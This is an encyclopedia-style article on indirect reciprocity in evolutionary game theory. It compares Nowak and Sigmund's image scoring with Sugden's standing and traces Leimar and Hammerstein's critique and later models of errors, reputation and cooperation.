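# Standing versus image scoring: Leimar and Hammerstein's critique and the debate over justified refusals to help

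## Two ways to judge a refusal to help: Sugden in 1986, Nowak and Sigmund in 1998

Indirect reciprocity is cooperation in which a person who helps someone later receives help from somebody else. It works through reputation, because people who see or hear of the help become more willing to help the helper. Evolutionary game theorists, who study how behaviors spread or die out according to their payoffs, have proposed several rules for keeping such reputations, and two of the earliest treat refusals differently. Image scoring lowers a person's reputation after any refusal to help. Under the older standing rule, a person can refuse someone who does not deserve help without losing good standing. In 2001 the biologists Olof Leimar and Peter Hammerstein argued that image scoring is not evolutionarily stable, and researchers have disagreed since about how much that matters and which rule people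 follow in practice.

### The donation game, stability and errors

Most of the literature uses the donation game, in which two players meet once, one as donor and the other as recipient. The donor can pay a cost c to give the recipient a larger benefit b. If the donor refuses, neither player gains or loses anything. A donor who considers only this encounter refuses, because the recipient will never be able to repay the help. Yet if everybody helps, and people are donors about as often as they are recipients, each person gains b − c for every two turns, one as donor and one as recipient. Reputation can make helping worthwhile for the donor when a refusal would lose them more in later help than the c it saves.

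A community that relies on reputation needs a social norm, which *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (2023) divides into an assessment rule and an action rule. The assessment rule determines how an act changes the donor's reputation, and the action rule determines whom a donor helps. Under the simplest action rule that uses reputation, a donor, called a discriminator, helps recipients with a good reputation and refuses those with a bad one.

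Theorists judge a strategy by whether it can last. In their models, players interact for a while, and each strategy then leaves offspring in proportion to its users' total payoff. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone uses it, no rare alternative can invade by natural selection. Strategies can also spread without biological reproduction. *The emergence of reciprocally beneficial cooperation* (Beraldo and Sugden, 2015) treats biological and economic problems of cooperation as having the same structure, with trial-and-error learning or the imitation of successful neighbours taking the place of natural selection.

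The test means little unless players sometimes make mistakes. If everyone intends to help and nobody ever slips, no refusals occur, so a player who would punish a refusal behaves exactly like one who would overlook it, and selection cannot favor either one. The anthropologists Panchanathan and Boyd (2004), in *Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem*, use this point to explain why errors are crucial to their model. An execution error occurs when a player does something other than what their strategy prescribes, for instance when illness or an accident prevents intended help. Everyone can still agree about who refused whom after such an error. A perception error occurs when an observer misreads what another player did, so two observers may hold different opinions of the same person.

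### Sugden's mutual aid game

The economist Robert Sugden arrived at the idea of good standing while studying how conventions arise without anyone designing them. His book *The Economics of Rights, Co-operation and Welfare* (1986, new edition 2005) covers conventions of property, mutual aid and the voluntary supply of public goods. Theoretical biology inspired the analysis, as Beraldo and Sugden recall, and biologists in turn took up its games, including the mutual aid game. Sugden's example of this game was the nineteenth-century sick club, whose members supported a fellow member who fell ill.

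In each round of the game, one member of a group of n, drawn at random, needs help, and each of the other n − 1 can give that person b at a personal cost of c. In the version that Panchanathan and Boyd use, another round follows with probability w, so the game lasts 1/(1 − w) rounds on average. Unlike the donation game, this game has many donors at once, but the incentives are much the same. In a club of ten where each donor's help costs 1 and is worth 2, a sick member receives 18 when everyone pays and the other nine lose 1 each, an average gain of 0.9 per member per round. A member who never pays but is always supported by the others averages 1.8. If support didn't depend on paying, each member would do better by keeping their money.

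The condition is good standing, which everyone starts with. A member loses it by refusing to help someone in good standing, even by mistake, but keeps it after refusing to help someone in bad standing. This second kind of refusal is a justified refusal, which the literature calls "justified defection". A member in bad standing can recover by helping. Under the lenient form of the rule, helping any needy member restores good standing, while the strict form requires helping a member in good standing.

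The standing strategy is the action rule that goes with this assessment. A player who follows it helps if their own standing is bad or the recipient's is good, and otherwise refuses. With the lenient form of recovery, the four possible cases have the following outcomes.

| Donor's standing | Recipient's standing | What the donor does | Donor's standing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Helps | Good |
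| Good | Bad | Refuses | Good |
| Bad | Good | Helps | Good |
| Bad | Bad | Helps | Good |

In the last case, one offender helps another because the donor wants to regain good standing, and the recipient happens to be the person in need. Under the strict form of recovery, the donor would lose c without regaining good standing, so the strategy makes sense only with the lenient form.

Suppose a member of the sick club misses a payment by accident. If somebody else falls ill next, the member pays, recovers good standing, and loses nothing further. If the member falls ill first, the others withhold their help but keep their own good standing, so nobody has grounds to refuse them later. The punishment lasts only until somebody else falls ill and the member can make amends.

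The same feature matters when two players meet repeatedly. Under Tit For Tat, which copies the other player's last move, a single slip can leave two players retaliating in turn indefinitely. In *The logic of contrition*, Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997) studied a variant called Contrite Tit For Tat, in which each player's choice depends on the standing of both. A player who has slipped accepts the retaliation and goes back to cooperating. They found the variant much better than plain Tit For Tat at overcoming execution errors when both players use it, and as good at invading a population of defectors, who never help. It was vulnerable to perception errors because contrition works only if both players agree about which of them is at fault.

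### Nowak and Sigmund's image scores

A year later two of those three researchers, the mathematical biologists Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund, published a model with a much simpler measure of reputation in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring* (1998). They took the concept of indirect reciprocity from the biologist Richard Alexander, who had argued that moral systems are systems of indirect reciprocity. In their model, each player has an image score that goes up by one when the player helps and down by one when the player refuses, whoever the recipient is. The recipient's score does not change.

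In Nowak and Sigmund's main simulation, scores run from −5 to +5, and every player starts at 0. A strategy is a whole number k between −5 and +6, and a player with strategy k helps if and only if the recipient's score is at least k. Players with k = −5 therefore help everyone, and players with k = +6 help no one. Nowak and Sigmund call every strategy with k of 0 or below cooperative, because its users will help a player who has not yet had the chance to act.

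The population has 100 players, with b = 1 and c = 0.1. Each generation has 125 random encounters, so the average player takes part in 2.5 of them, as donor or recipient. Two players hardly ever meet twice, which rules out direct repayment. The population starts with a random mix of strategies and by generation 20 has narrowed mainly to k = −4, −1 and 0. By generation 150 nearly everyone uses k = 0, and by generation 166 every other strategy has died out. Of the cooperative strategies, k = 0 is the most demanding. Players who use it help newcomers but refuse anyone who has refused more often than they have helped.

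This first run had no mutation, so a lost strategy could not return. When Nowak and Sigmund gave each offspring a 0.001 chance of adopting a random strategy and raised the number of encounters to 300 per generation, cooperation came and went in endless cycles. When everyone helps, discriminators have nobody to refuse, so indiscriminate helpers do just as well and can multiply by chance. Once there are enough of them, defectors can exploit them and take over, until discriminators drive the defectors out again. Cooperative populations lasted much longer in runs without indiscriminate helpers.

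Nowak and Sigmund also tested a version in which players don't all know each other's scores. About ten randomly chosen players watch each encounter, and only they and the recipient update their view of the donor. Each player keeps a private list of scores, with 0 for strangers. Cooperative strategies made up 90% of the population on average in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100, even though the number of encounters grew in proportion to group size. Ten onlookers are half of a group of 20 but a tenth of a group of 100, so most players in the larger group know little about the players they meet.

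A simpler model with only two scores, 1 after helping and 0 after refusing, gave them an exact condition. In each round a player is equally likely to be donor or recipient, and another round follows with probability w. A discriminator knows a given recipient's score with probability q and otherwise assumes that it is good. Now put a single defector among discriminators. A discriminator earns (b − c)/2 per round on average. The defector never pays c and receives full help until the first turn as donor, when the refusal lowers the defector's score. From then on only donors who do not know the score will help, which is worth b(1 − q)/2 per round. Over a lifetime the discriminator's advantage comes to

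(bq − c) / 2(1 − w) − bq / (2 − w).

The first term is the help that a bad score costs the defector, less the costs the defector avoids. The second is a correction for the rounds before the defector has been a donor, when the score is still good. The whole expression is positive only if w is greater than 2c/(bq + c). Since w must be less than 1, this is possible only if

q > c/b.

Discriminators can keep defectors out only if the chance of knowing a recipient's score exceeds the ratio of cost to benefit. Nowak and Sigmund compare this condition to Hamilton's rule, under which natural selection favours help between relatives when their degree of relatedness exceeds the same ratio. With a benefit of 1, a cost of 0.1 and complete information, an average of about 1.2 rounds per lifetime is enough to keep defectors out. The condition does not protect discriminators from the indiscriminate helpers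 behind the cycles, nor does it show how discriminators would fare against players who use reputation in some other way.

In a further set of simulations, donors also consider their own score. Each player has a second number, h, and under an "and" strategy helps only if the recipient's score is at least k and the player's own score is below h. The rationale is that someone with a high score gains little by raising it further. When everyone knew every score, the most common strategy was k = 0 with h = 1. A player who has reached a score of 1 under this strategy refuses even a deserving recipient, falls back to 0, and still qualifies for help from others using the same strategy. When only some players saw each act, the most common strategy was k = 0 with h = 4, because a donor then needs extra good deeds to be sure that enough players have noticed.

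Under an "or" strategy, a player helps if the recipient's score is at least k or the player's own score is below h. Players with a low score can therefore raise it by helping anyone. This is the action rule of Sugden's standing strategy, with scores in place of standing, but the assessment rule is still image scoring, so every refusal lowers a player's score by one point. With "or" strategies, players cooperated in 70% of encounters under full information and 80% under partial information, compared with 55% and 57% with "and" strategies. However, unconditional defectors benefited because players discriminated less between recipients, and they were the most common single type. Cooperation also depended on some players refusing to help low scorers, since it fell below 0.1% when Nowak and Sigmund let players consider only their own score.

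*Nature* published the image-scoring paper on 11 June 1998, and image scoring became the leading account of indirect reciprocity. Part of its appeal was that it demands little of the players. Panchanathan and Boyd (2003), comparing the two approaches in *A tale of two defectors*, noted that image scorers need to attend only to what others did, which is first-order information. Standing also requires second-order information, meaning the recipient's reputation or past conduct.

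### Ann, Bob and Cal

An example shows what the extra information is for. Ann, Bob and Cal all begin in good standing with an image score of 0. Cal needs help, and Bob refuses. Both rules count this against Bob. His score falls to −1, and he loses good standing because Cal was in good standing. Then Bob needs help, and Ann refuses him.

Under image scoring, Ann's score also falls to −1. If the next donor she meets uses k = 0, that donor will refuse to help her and lose a point for doing so. Under Sugden's rule, Ann's refusal was justified, so she remains in good standing, and the next donor who follows the standing strategy will help her. But to judge her refusal justified, an observer has to know that Bob was in bad standing, which means knowing what he did to Cal and that Cal had done nothing to deserve it. Someone who saw only that Ann refused could not tell her refusal from Bob's unjustified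 one.

Nowak and Sigmund were aware of both points. They mention that their discriminators differ from strategies based on standing, and write that a discriminator who refuses a low scorer "pays for this by having his own score reduced." In their simulations, discriminators like Ann keep defectors in check. But Ann's own prospects depend on her score, not Bob's. With their values for cost and benefit, refusing him saves her 0.1, but she may later miss out on help worth 1 because of the lost point. Helping him would raise her score as much as helping Cal would. If other people will judge her only by whether she helped, does Ann have any reason to refuse Bob?

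## Leimar and Hammerstein's case against image scoring, 2001

In *Evolution of cooperation through indirect reciprocity* (2001), published in the *Proceedings of the Royal Society B*, Leimar and Hammerstein concluded that a self-interested donor has no reason to consider the recipient's score. The donor will probably never meet the recipient again, so her decision can affect the help she gets later only through her own score. Her decision has the same effect on that score, and helping has the same cost, whoever the recipient is. She should therefore help when a better score is worth more to her than the cost of helping and refuse when it is worth less, regardless of the recipient's score.

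Image scorers may help when a higher score is of little use to them and refuse when they need one. A player with k = 0 and a score of +4 gives up c to help a newcomer, although a fifth point will hardly bring it more help. With a score of 0, the same player refuses to help someone at −1, although dropping to −1 itself means that other players with k = 0 will refuse to help it.

Later writers usually summarize the critique by describing what players lose when they refuse to help low scorers. The review *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, for example, describes a player who correctly refuses a low scorer, loses score and may then go without help. Takahashi and Mashima (2006), in *The importance of subjectivity in perceptual errors*, explain that image scorers hurt one another in this way, while people who always help never get a bad reputation. Sigmund, one of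 the inventors of image scoring, came to agree. His 2012 paper, *Moral assessment and moral hazard in indirect reciprocity*, attributes the failure of discriminators partly to their "paradoxical nature", since a discriminator who punishes a player with a bad image gets a bad image too.

This summary is right, but it describes one consequence of a broader argument. Leimar and Hammerstein's reasoning suggests that people who help everyone are less of a threat to image scorers than people who help anybody when their own score is too low and nobody otherwise. If the harm to the punisher were the only problem, people who help everyone would be the main threat.

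### How own-score strategies invade

This competitor can be described as a player who uses only Nowak and Sigmund's threshold h. With h = 1, the player helps whenever their own score is below 1 and otherwise refuses. Nowak and Sigmund had simulated such players only among themselves, and cooperation nearly disappeared. Leimar and Hammerstein asked what happens when such a player appears among image scorers.

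Suppose that everyone else uses k = 0 and nobody makes errors. Everyone starts at 0, so everyone qualifies for help, and the k = 0 players help at every turn as donor while their scores climb without limit. The newcomer with h = 1 alternates between helping, which raises its score to 1, and refusing, which returns it to 0. Its score never drops below 0, so the others always help it, but in the long run it helps only half as often as they do. For every two turns, one as donor and one as recipient, a k = 0 player earns b − c and the newcomer's average approaches b − c/2. With b = 1 and c = 0.25, these payoffs are 0.75 and 0.875, so the newcomer's strategy spreads.

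Image scorers could protect themselves against this by adopting h = 1 too, alongside k = 0, as the most successful players did in one of Nowak and Sigmund's simulations. As long as nobody makes errors, every score stays at 0 or 1, so a player with h = 1 alone behaves exactly like the rest and has no advantage.

Execution errors break the tie, because a donor at 0 sometimes meets someone who meant to help, failed, and dropped from 0 to −1. A donor who uses only h = 1 helps this person, rises to 1, and refuses at the next turn, which brings the score back to 0. A donor who also applies k = 0 refuses, drops to −1, and must help a recipient with a higher score at the next turn to get back to 0. After two turns both donors have the same score and each has helped once, losing c. But the one who refused first has spent the interval at −1, where others withhold help worth b. Refusing first only delayed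 the loss of c and left a chance that the game would end before it happened.

Selection therefore favors h = 1 alone in this population as well. Players with this strategy help defectors as readily as anyone else, so as they spread, a good score matters less and a defector loses less by never helping. Eventually defectors do best and take over.

### Genetic drift and the island model

If image scoring is easy to invade, something else must explain why players cooperated for long periods in Nowak and Sigmund's simulations. Leimar and Hammerstein attributed this cooperation to genetic drift, the random change in how common each strategy is, together with the small loss of fitness from helping.

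Drift is strong in small populations, and Nowak and Sigmund's had 100 players. With a mutation rate of 0.001, a new mutant appeared about once every ten generations, and only some mutants could exploit image scorers. Those that could might easily die out by chance. At a cost of c = 0.1, a player with h = 1 among players with k = 0 earns at most about 6% more than they do. By a rule of thumb in population genetics, the chance that a single mutant takes over is about twice its advantage, or roughly one in nine here. A higher cost makes selection stronger, because the mutant's whole advantage comes from avoiding that cost.

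To limit drift, Leimar and Hammerstein used an island model, which divides the population into separate groups. Players interact only within their own group, but some members of each new generation descend from parents in other groups (gene flow). A strategy that dies out by chance in one group can therefore return from another, and a strategy that spreads by chance has to compete with strategies that did better in other groups. Chance changes in different groups also tend to cancel out, so payoffs have more influence on which strategies last.

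If drift sustained the cooperation in Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, image scoring might still persist in a small, isolated community, but not because it serves the interests of the people who use it. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* reports that Leimar and Hammerstein found Sugden's standing strategy better at establishing cooperation in the more complex population.

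Fixed thresholds such as h = 1 may also understate the danger to image scorers. The best threshold depends on how demanding other players are at the time, and a fixed number cannot adjust to that. A player who could estimate the value of a better score and act on that estimate would be a stronger competitor.

### When standing is stable

Under Sugden's rule, a donor has a selfish reason to consider the recipient's standing, because a donor who refuses to help loses good standing only if the refusal is unjustified. Whether this is enough to sustain cooperation depends on how much a donor benefits from good standing.

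Suppose a group of n players has an average of m interactions per generation, each between a random donor and a random recipient. The probability that another interaction follows is always the same, so it must be (m − 1)/m. Nearly everyone uses the standing strategy and is in good standing. One player has just refused a deserving recipient, and will miss out on b every time they need help until their next turn as donor, when they can make amends. Let r be the average number of times they miss out.

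In the next interaction, if there is one, the player is the recipient with probability 1/n and misses b once. The player is the donor with probability 1/n and recovers. In every other case, and also after being the recipient, the player is still in bad standing and can expect r further losses. So

r = ((m − 1)/m) × (1/n + (1 − 1/n) r),

which gives

r = (m − 1)/(n + m − 1).

Losing good standing therefore costs rb on average, while the refusal saves c. The standing strategy is stable if

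rb > c.

The same inequality covers a donor in bad standing, who gives up c to recover a good standing worth rb and so should help any recipient. A donor in good standing who meets someone in bad standing gains nothing by helping and saves c by refusing. Because execution errors regularly put people in bad standing, those who help everyone keep giving help that brings them nothing in return, and they do worse than players using the standing strategy. Image scorers had no such advantage over indiscriminate helpers.

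With n = 100 and m = 500, r is 499/599, or about 0.83. If b = 1 and c = 0.25, a donor who refuses a deserving recipient saves 0.25 and loses 0.83 on average, so the condition holds easily. It would hold even with the 125 interactions per generation in Nowak and Sigmund's first simulation, where r is about 0.55.

### The objection from perception errors

Nowak and Sigmund had known about standing. In a companion to their 1998 paper, they called Sugden's strategy a good approximation to how indirect reciprocity works in human communities, but they expected perception errors to cause trouble for it. An onlooker can mistake a justified refusal for an unjustified one, and one such mistake can lead to others. They argued that image scoring demands less of the players and still works.

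An example from Takahashi and Mashima shows how a mistake spreads. Player X, who is in good standing, sees A help somebody but mistakes it for a refusal. X later refuses to help A, believing this is justified. Everyone else saw correctly what A did, so they think X has refused someone in good standing. They now refuse X, and anyone who missed or misread part of this sequence may then think badly of them. A player who always helps never loses good standing in this way.

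Leimar and Hammerstein worked out how much misperception the standing strategy can tolerate. Let v be the share of apparent defections that are really misperceived help. When X believes that A has defected, the belief is wrong with probability v, and in that case refusing A costs X good standing, worth rb. Refusing saves c and carries an expected loss of vrb, so X should refuse only if c is greater than vrb. X should still help people who appear to be in good standing, which requires c to be less than rb. The condition for stability becomes

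vrb < c < rb.

Perception errors thus add a lower limit on the cost of helping. If that cost is very small, it is safer to help everyone than to risk punishing an innocent person.

Leimar and Hammerstein compared two cases with the same values of n, m, b and c as above and a total error rate of 0.05. When execution errors and perception errors each had a rate of 0.025, about half of all apparent defections were misperceptions. The lower limit was then about 0.42, above the cost of 0.25, so the condition failed. When the rate was 0.04 for execution errors and 0.01 for perception errors, about a fifth of apparent defections were misperceptions. The lower limit was then about 0.17, so the condition held. The result therefore depends on how often apparent offenders are real ones as well as on how many mistakes people make.

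Even where the condition failed, the standing strategy persisted in a mixture with unconditional cooperators. This is probably because fewer people are left to punish a mistaken refusal as unconditional cooperators multiply, so refusing becomes less risky. In a rough calculation with a rate of 0.025 for both kinds of error, a donor who refuses an apparent offender can expect to lose as much as it saves by not helping when about 60% of the population follows the standing strategy. At that point, a refusal that everyone sees as unjustified still loses the donor about 0.5 in later help, twice what it saves, so defectors gain nothing.

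Takahashi and Mashima were less confident that standing would survive. They pointed out that theorists had modeled perception errors in two ways. In some models all observers misread an act in the same way, so they still agree about reputations, and a refusal based on the mistake looks justified to everyone. In others each observer makes separate mistakes, as in the case of X and A. They argued that with separate mistakes, unconditional helpers can outdo standing players and multiply until defectors take over. The simulations they started from had a single group, without the gene flow that Leimar and Hammerstein had used to limit drift. They proposed an assessment rule under which only help given to a good person earns a good reputation. This rule penalizes people who help everyone, but it also counts a justified refusal as bad.

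The objection applies to image scoring too. Sigmund considers what happens when each person sees only some of the interactions and keeps a private opinion of everyone else. He compares image scoring with a close relative of standing, under which helping anyone is good, refusing a good person is bad and refusing a bad person is good. If a fraction ε of intended help fails, and two observers' opinions of the same person are nearly independent, the share of good opinions under the second rule settles at

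1/(1 + √ε).

With a failure rate of 0.04, this is about 83%. In a population of only image scorers, everyone ends up with a bad image, because each failure provokes refusals that themselves count as bad. Image scorers need less information to judge an act, but they cannot stop an accidental refusal from leading to more refusals.

### What Leimar and Hammerstein left open

One of Leimar and Hammerstein's reservations about their own alternative was that a reputation for helping might matter as a signal of quality. If only strong or wealthy individuals can help often, others may seek them out as partners or avoid challenging them, even without a norm about who deserves help. Nowak and Sigmund thought image scoring offered a simple explanation for the behavior of Arabian babblers, birds whose group members compete to help and sometimes interfere with one another's helping. But this competition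 could also arise because helping signals strength, and the donation game alone cannot separate the two explanations.

Standing also requires people to agree about roles. In the donation game the rules determine who is the donor and who is the recipient, so everyone knows who should help. In Sugden's sick club the members could tell who should receive help by seeing who was ill. In other settings, a person accused of refusing may reply that the other person did not need help, or that somebody else was better placed to give it. People who disagree about such claims will disagree about standing even if they all saw the same events.

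Leimar and Hammerstein also doubted how much anyone can learn from simulations with only a few strategies, since a strategy may seem stable only because the one that would defeat it is missing. A model in Nowak and Sigmund's companion paper illustrates the problem. Its population contains only defectors, discriminators and people who help everyone, and each player is donor twice and recipient twice. With b = 1 and c = 0.1, defectors cannot invade a cooperative population if discriminators make up more than 20% of it. If discriminators make up between 11% and 20%, defectors first multiply by exploiting the people who help everyone, then die out, leaving a larger share of discriminators. Frequent attacks by defectors can therefore protect cooperation. However, the model includes no players who consider their own score, so it cannot show whether cooperation would survive if they were present.

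The same caution applies to the evidence for standing. Sigmund counts 4,096 possible strategies even with two grades of reputation, when both how an act is judged and whether a donor helps can depend on the reputations of donor and recipient.

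## Panchanathan and Boyd on errors, and attempts to rescue simple scoring, 2003 to 2026

Leimar and Hammerstein criticized a version of image scoring with many possible scores. In *A tale of two defectors*, Panchanathan and Boyd showed that execution errors alone also make image scoring fail in its simplest form, which has only two scores, good and bad.

### How errors undermine image scoring

Brandt and Sigmund (2005), in *The Good, the Bad and the Discriminator*, find the same dynamics as Panchanathan and Boyd in a model where every player is a donor once and a recipient once in each round, always with different partners. Another round follows with probability w, and intended help fails with probability e. The population consists of unconditional cooperators, defectors and discriminators, and z is the discriminators' share.

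Assume for now that everyone knows every score. A donor who helps pays c and gets a good score. The score matters only if there is another round, which has probability w, and only if the next donor is a discriminator, which has probability z. That discriminator will try to help and will succeed with probability 1 − e. One act of help therefore returns, on average,

w(1 − e)zb.

The recipient's score does not appear in this expression. Let b = 3, c = 1, w = 0.9 and e = 0.05, and let nearly everyone be a discriminator. Each act of help then returns about 2.57, a net gain of 1.57 after subtracting c. Discriminators forgo this gain whenever they meet someone with a bad score, while unconditional cooperators collect it. Errors always leave some people with bad scores, so unconditional cooperators do better and spread.

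This is Leimar and Hammerstein's own-score argument in a simpler setting, where only a donor's latest act determines their score. A good score is therefore worth the same to every donor at every turn, so a donor who ignores the recipient should either always help or never help. The invader thus differs from the one in Leimar and Hammerstein's argument, who helps only when their own score is low.

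As unconditional cooperators spread, z falls and the return on helping falls with it. The return equals the cost when

z = c / (w(1 − e)b),

which is about 0.39 with these numbers. Helping now earns exactly as much as refusing, so all three types have the same payoff, including defectors. Selection no longer removes a defector who appears by mutation, and chance can increase the number of defectors at the expense of the unconditional cooperators. Brandt and Sigmund show what happens next if players know most scores but not all of them. While defectors are few, a small drop in the discriminators' share corrects itself. Once defectors are numerous, a drop of the same size lets them take over.

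Missing information also raises the share of discriminators needed for cooperation. If q is again the chance that a donor knows a given recipient's score, the critical share becomes c/(wq(1 − e)b), which is about 0.49 when q = 0.8. When q is below 0.39, helping is not advantageous even if everyone discriminates. Panchanathan and Boyd likewise found that indirect reciprocity is highly sensitive to the availability of information, and that where it does evolve, selection should favor trusting strangers.

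Under standing, a donor who refuses to help loses later help only if the refusal was unjustified. The table shows the net effect of refusing when nearly everyone discriminates, using the same numbers as before.

| Recipient's reputation | Refusing under image scoring | Refusing under standing |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Loses 1.57 | Loses 1.57 |
| Bad | Loses 1.57 | Gains 1 |

Errors undermine image scoring, but they protect standing because an unconditional cooperator who meets someone in bad standing gets a payoff 1 lower than a discriminator would. Panchanathan and Boyd describe the extra knowledge that standing requires as information about intent.

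### Using mutual aid to pay for public goods

In their 2004 paper, Panchanathan and Boyd put the free refusal to further use. Members of a group first decide whether to pay C toward a public good and then play Sugden's mutual aid game. A type called Shunners contribute, and refuse aid to anyone who did not, since non-contributors stay in bad standing for life. In most models of punishment, people who leave the punishing to others do better than those who punish, which is the second-order free rider problem. Shunners avoid it because their way of punishing saves them money. They keep defectors out if their earnings from mutual aid exceed the contribution:

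((n − 1)/n) × ((1 − e)/(1 − w)) × (b − c)(1 − we) > C.

In Panchanathan and Boyd's example, with n = 100, b = 2, c = 1, w = 0.95 and e = 0.05, the left side of the condition is about 17.9 and C is 5. The condition doesn't include the value of the public good, so the same threat could make people contribute to something worth less than their contributions.

In *Second-order free-riding problem solved?*, Fowler (2005) objected that the model omits people who contribute to the public good and then accept aid without giving any. In a simplified version of the model, cooperation breaks down once such people enter. Panchanathan and Boyd published a reply alongside the objection. Their original rules do penalize this behavior, because a contributor who refuses to help a deserving member loses good standing until the next time they help. In the example above, a single contributor who never gave aid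 would collect about 1.9 from the mutual aid game, compared with 17.9 for a Shunner. Fowler's free riders therefore threaten cooperation only where the other members do not hold refusals of aid against them.

### Does reputation have to excuse refusals?

The best evidence that it does comes from a search by the biologists Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa. They combined 16 action rules with 256 assessment rules, which gives the 4,096 strategies that Sigmund counted, and looked for those that are evolutionarily stable and sustain a high level of cooperation. They found eight, now called the "leading eight". Brandt and Sigmund (2005) point out in *Indirect reciprocity, image-scoring and moral hazard* that all eight distinguish justified refusals from unjustified ones. Under all eight, helping a good person earns a good reputation, refusing to help a good person earns a bad reputation, and a good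 person who refuses to help a bad person stays good. The eight differ only in how they rate three cases: a good person who helps a bad person, a bad person who helps a bad person, and a bad person who refuses to help a bad person. Sugden's standing, with the lenient form of recovery, is among the eight.

Ohtsuki and Iwasa's search covered only the donation game, with two grades of reputation on which everyone agrees. A strategy passed only if a population in which everyone used it could resist every alternative. Most attempts to rescue simpler scoring change one of these conditions.

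The biologist Michael Fishman found, for instance, that a mixed population of discriminators and unconditional cooperators can repel defectors, even with errors, if everyone plays the same fixed number of rounds. The likely reason is that nobody has a bad score when all players start together, so discriminators help everyone at first, when a good score is most valuable because the most rounds remain, and refuse people mainly later. Panchanathan and Boyd had assumed a constant chance of another round, so in their model the value of a good score never changes.

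Brandt and Sigmund doubted both assumptions, since people outside a laboratory join a community at different times. In their model, players enter one by one, so a newcomer meets people of every age and reputation. Fishman's mixture fails in this model even with a fixed number of rounds. It also fails if discriminators distrust strangers, or if they help whenever the recipient's score is good or their own is bad. Defectors earn as much as the two kinds of helpers whenever those helpers earn equal amounts.

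Brandt and Sigmund's own remedy was to let each player's circle of acquaintances grow with age, so that older donors know more scores than younger ones. A mixture of discriminators and unconditional cooperators can then be stable against defectors if players are well informed on average and most live beyond their first round. Young discriminators help freely because they know little about anyone, and refuse more people as they learn. They note that this implies people should become "more tightfisted with age."

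Berger and Grüne (2014), in *Evolutionary Stability of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring*, attributed the failure of image scoring to judging people by a single act. In their model, donors see a random sample of a recipient's past acts and help if it contains no more than a set number of refusals. When donors see only one act, cooperation always decays, because if people have helped in a fraction p of their past encounters and intended help fails with probability e, discriminators now help in only (1 − e)p of theirs. Cooperation can last if donors see two or more acts and tolerate some refusals.

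If donors see two of a recipient's past acts and refuse only when both were refusals, everyone ends up helping in about 94.7% of encounters when e = 0.05. An unconditional cooperator helps in 95%, but this slightly better record attracts hardly any additional help. A stricter player who refuses after seeing even one refusal helps in only 85% of encounters and receives less help as a result. Refusing only after two refusals beats both alternatives if the cost of helping is between about 10% and 19% of the benefit. When the cost is a third of the benefit, as in the earlier example with b = 3 and c = 1, the stricter player invades.

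Berger and Grüne test each strategy only against others that apply a threshold to the recipient's record. In their model, the help a player receives depends on how often the player helps, not on whom the player helps. A player who ignored recipients' records and helped at the most profitable rate would therefore do at least as well as the tolerant discriminator, and usually better. Letting players see more past acts removes the advantage of unconditional cooperators but does not answer Leimar and Hammerstein's objection.

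The economists Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2020) started from that objection in *Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records*. If a record contains only a person's own acts, a player has a reason to treat good and bad partners differently only if the immediate cost of cooperating depends on which kind of partner they face. In the donation game, this cost is always c. In other versions of the prisoner's dilemma, where both players act at once, it can be lower when the partner cooperates. Mobbing a predator, for example, is less dangerous when others join in.

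Clark and colleagues set the payoff for mutual cooperation at 1 and for mutual defection at 0. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 1 + g, and the cooperator gets −l. Each player's record counts the player's own defections, justified or not, along with any cooperation that others mistakenly record as defection. Two players cooperate if both their counts are below a limit, and otherwise both defect. A record that reaches the limit stays bad for life. The limit has to be high enough that accidents do not ruin most people and low enough that people with clean records cannot defect at leisure. Such a limit exists, when lives are long and mistakes rare, if

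g < l/(1 + l).

With g = 0.5 and l = 2.5, the condition holds, and up to about 71% of players can cooperate. In the donation game, g and l both equal c/(b − c), so the condition fails for any b and c. Clark and colleagues also show that no strategy based on such records can give players a strict reason to cooperate when g is at least as large as l. Records of a person's own acts can therefore replace standing in some social dilemmas, but not in the donation game, which the dispute was originally about.

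Kawakatsu, Murase and colleagues (2026), in *A model of local and global reciprocity*, return to the donation game and keep image scoring with two scores, but change who meets whom. Each player belongs to a small neighborhood and interacts with a neighbor in a fraction λ of rounds and with a stranger in the rest. Players play Tit For Tat with neighbors, copying the neighbor's most recent act within the neighborhood, and treat strangers as discriminators would. All these acts count toward a public score.

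Neighbors give each type of invader a different problem. An unconditional cooperator keeps helping neighbors who sometimes refuse, so it earns less than they do at home. Its steady help also lets those neighbors build up good scores, which bring them help from strangers. A defector soon stops all cooperation in its neighborhood and earns no more there than its neighbors do, while its bad score costs it the help of strangers. Local encounters thus have to be common enough to keep out unconditional cooperators and rare enough to keep out defectors. In neighborhoods of two, some value of λ achieves both if

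b/c > 1 / ((1 − 2α)(1 − ε)),

where α is the chance that observers assign the wrong score and ε is the chance that intended help fails. With both at 0.1, the benefit must be at least 1.39 times the cost. Larger neighborhoods make the balance harder to strike, and in sufficiently large ones no value of λ may work. Kawakatsu and colleagues tested the combination against unconditional cooperators and defectors, but not against players who consider their own score, so it has yet to face the competitor that Leimar and Hammerstein thought most dangerous.

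### Where standing itself fails

Standing resolves the donor's dilemma only if other people agree that the recipient was bad. Panchanathan and Boyd assumed that they do, and left perception errors out of their 2004 model because the mathematics became intractable. The leading eight rest on the same assumption. If people form private opinions and sometimes misread what they see, most of the eight are no longer stable.

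Under Sigmund's formula for private opinions, if 5% of intended help fails, about 82% of opinions are good. So when a donor refuses someone they consider bad, about 82% of observers think well of that person and condemn the refusal. With b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9, the donor saves 1 by refusing but loses about 2.1 in expected help from a next donor who saw the refusal. This fails the condition Leimar and Hammerstein had derived for perception errors, and it gives donors the same reason to help everyone as they have under image scoring.

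Gossip, a central record or graded judgments can bring opinions back into agreement. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* replaces the labels good and bad with graded scores, and has people help anyone whose score is above a threshold. A single misread act then seldom changes whether a person receives help, and four of the leading eight assessment rules sustain cooperation even though opinions are private and unreliable. Disagreement is less of a problem for the simple records of Clark and colleagues, who expect it to matter little as long as each partner knows how the other sees them before acting.

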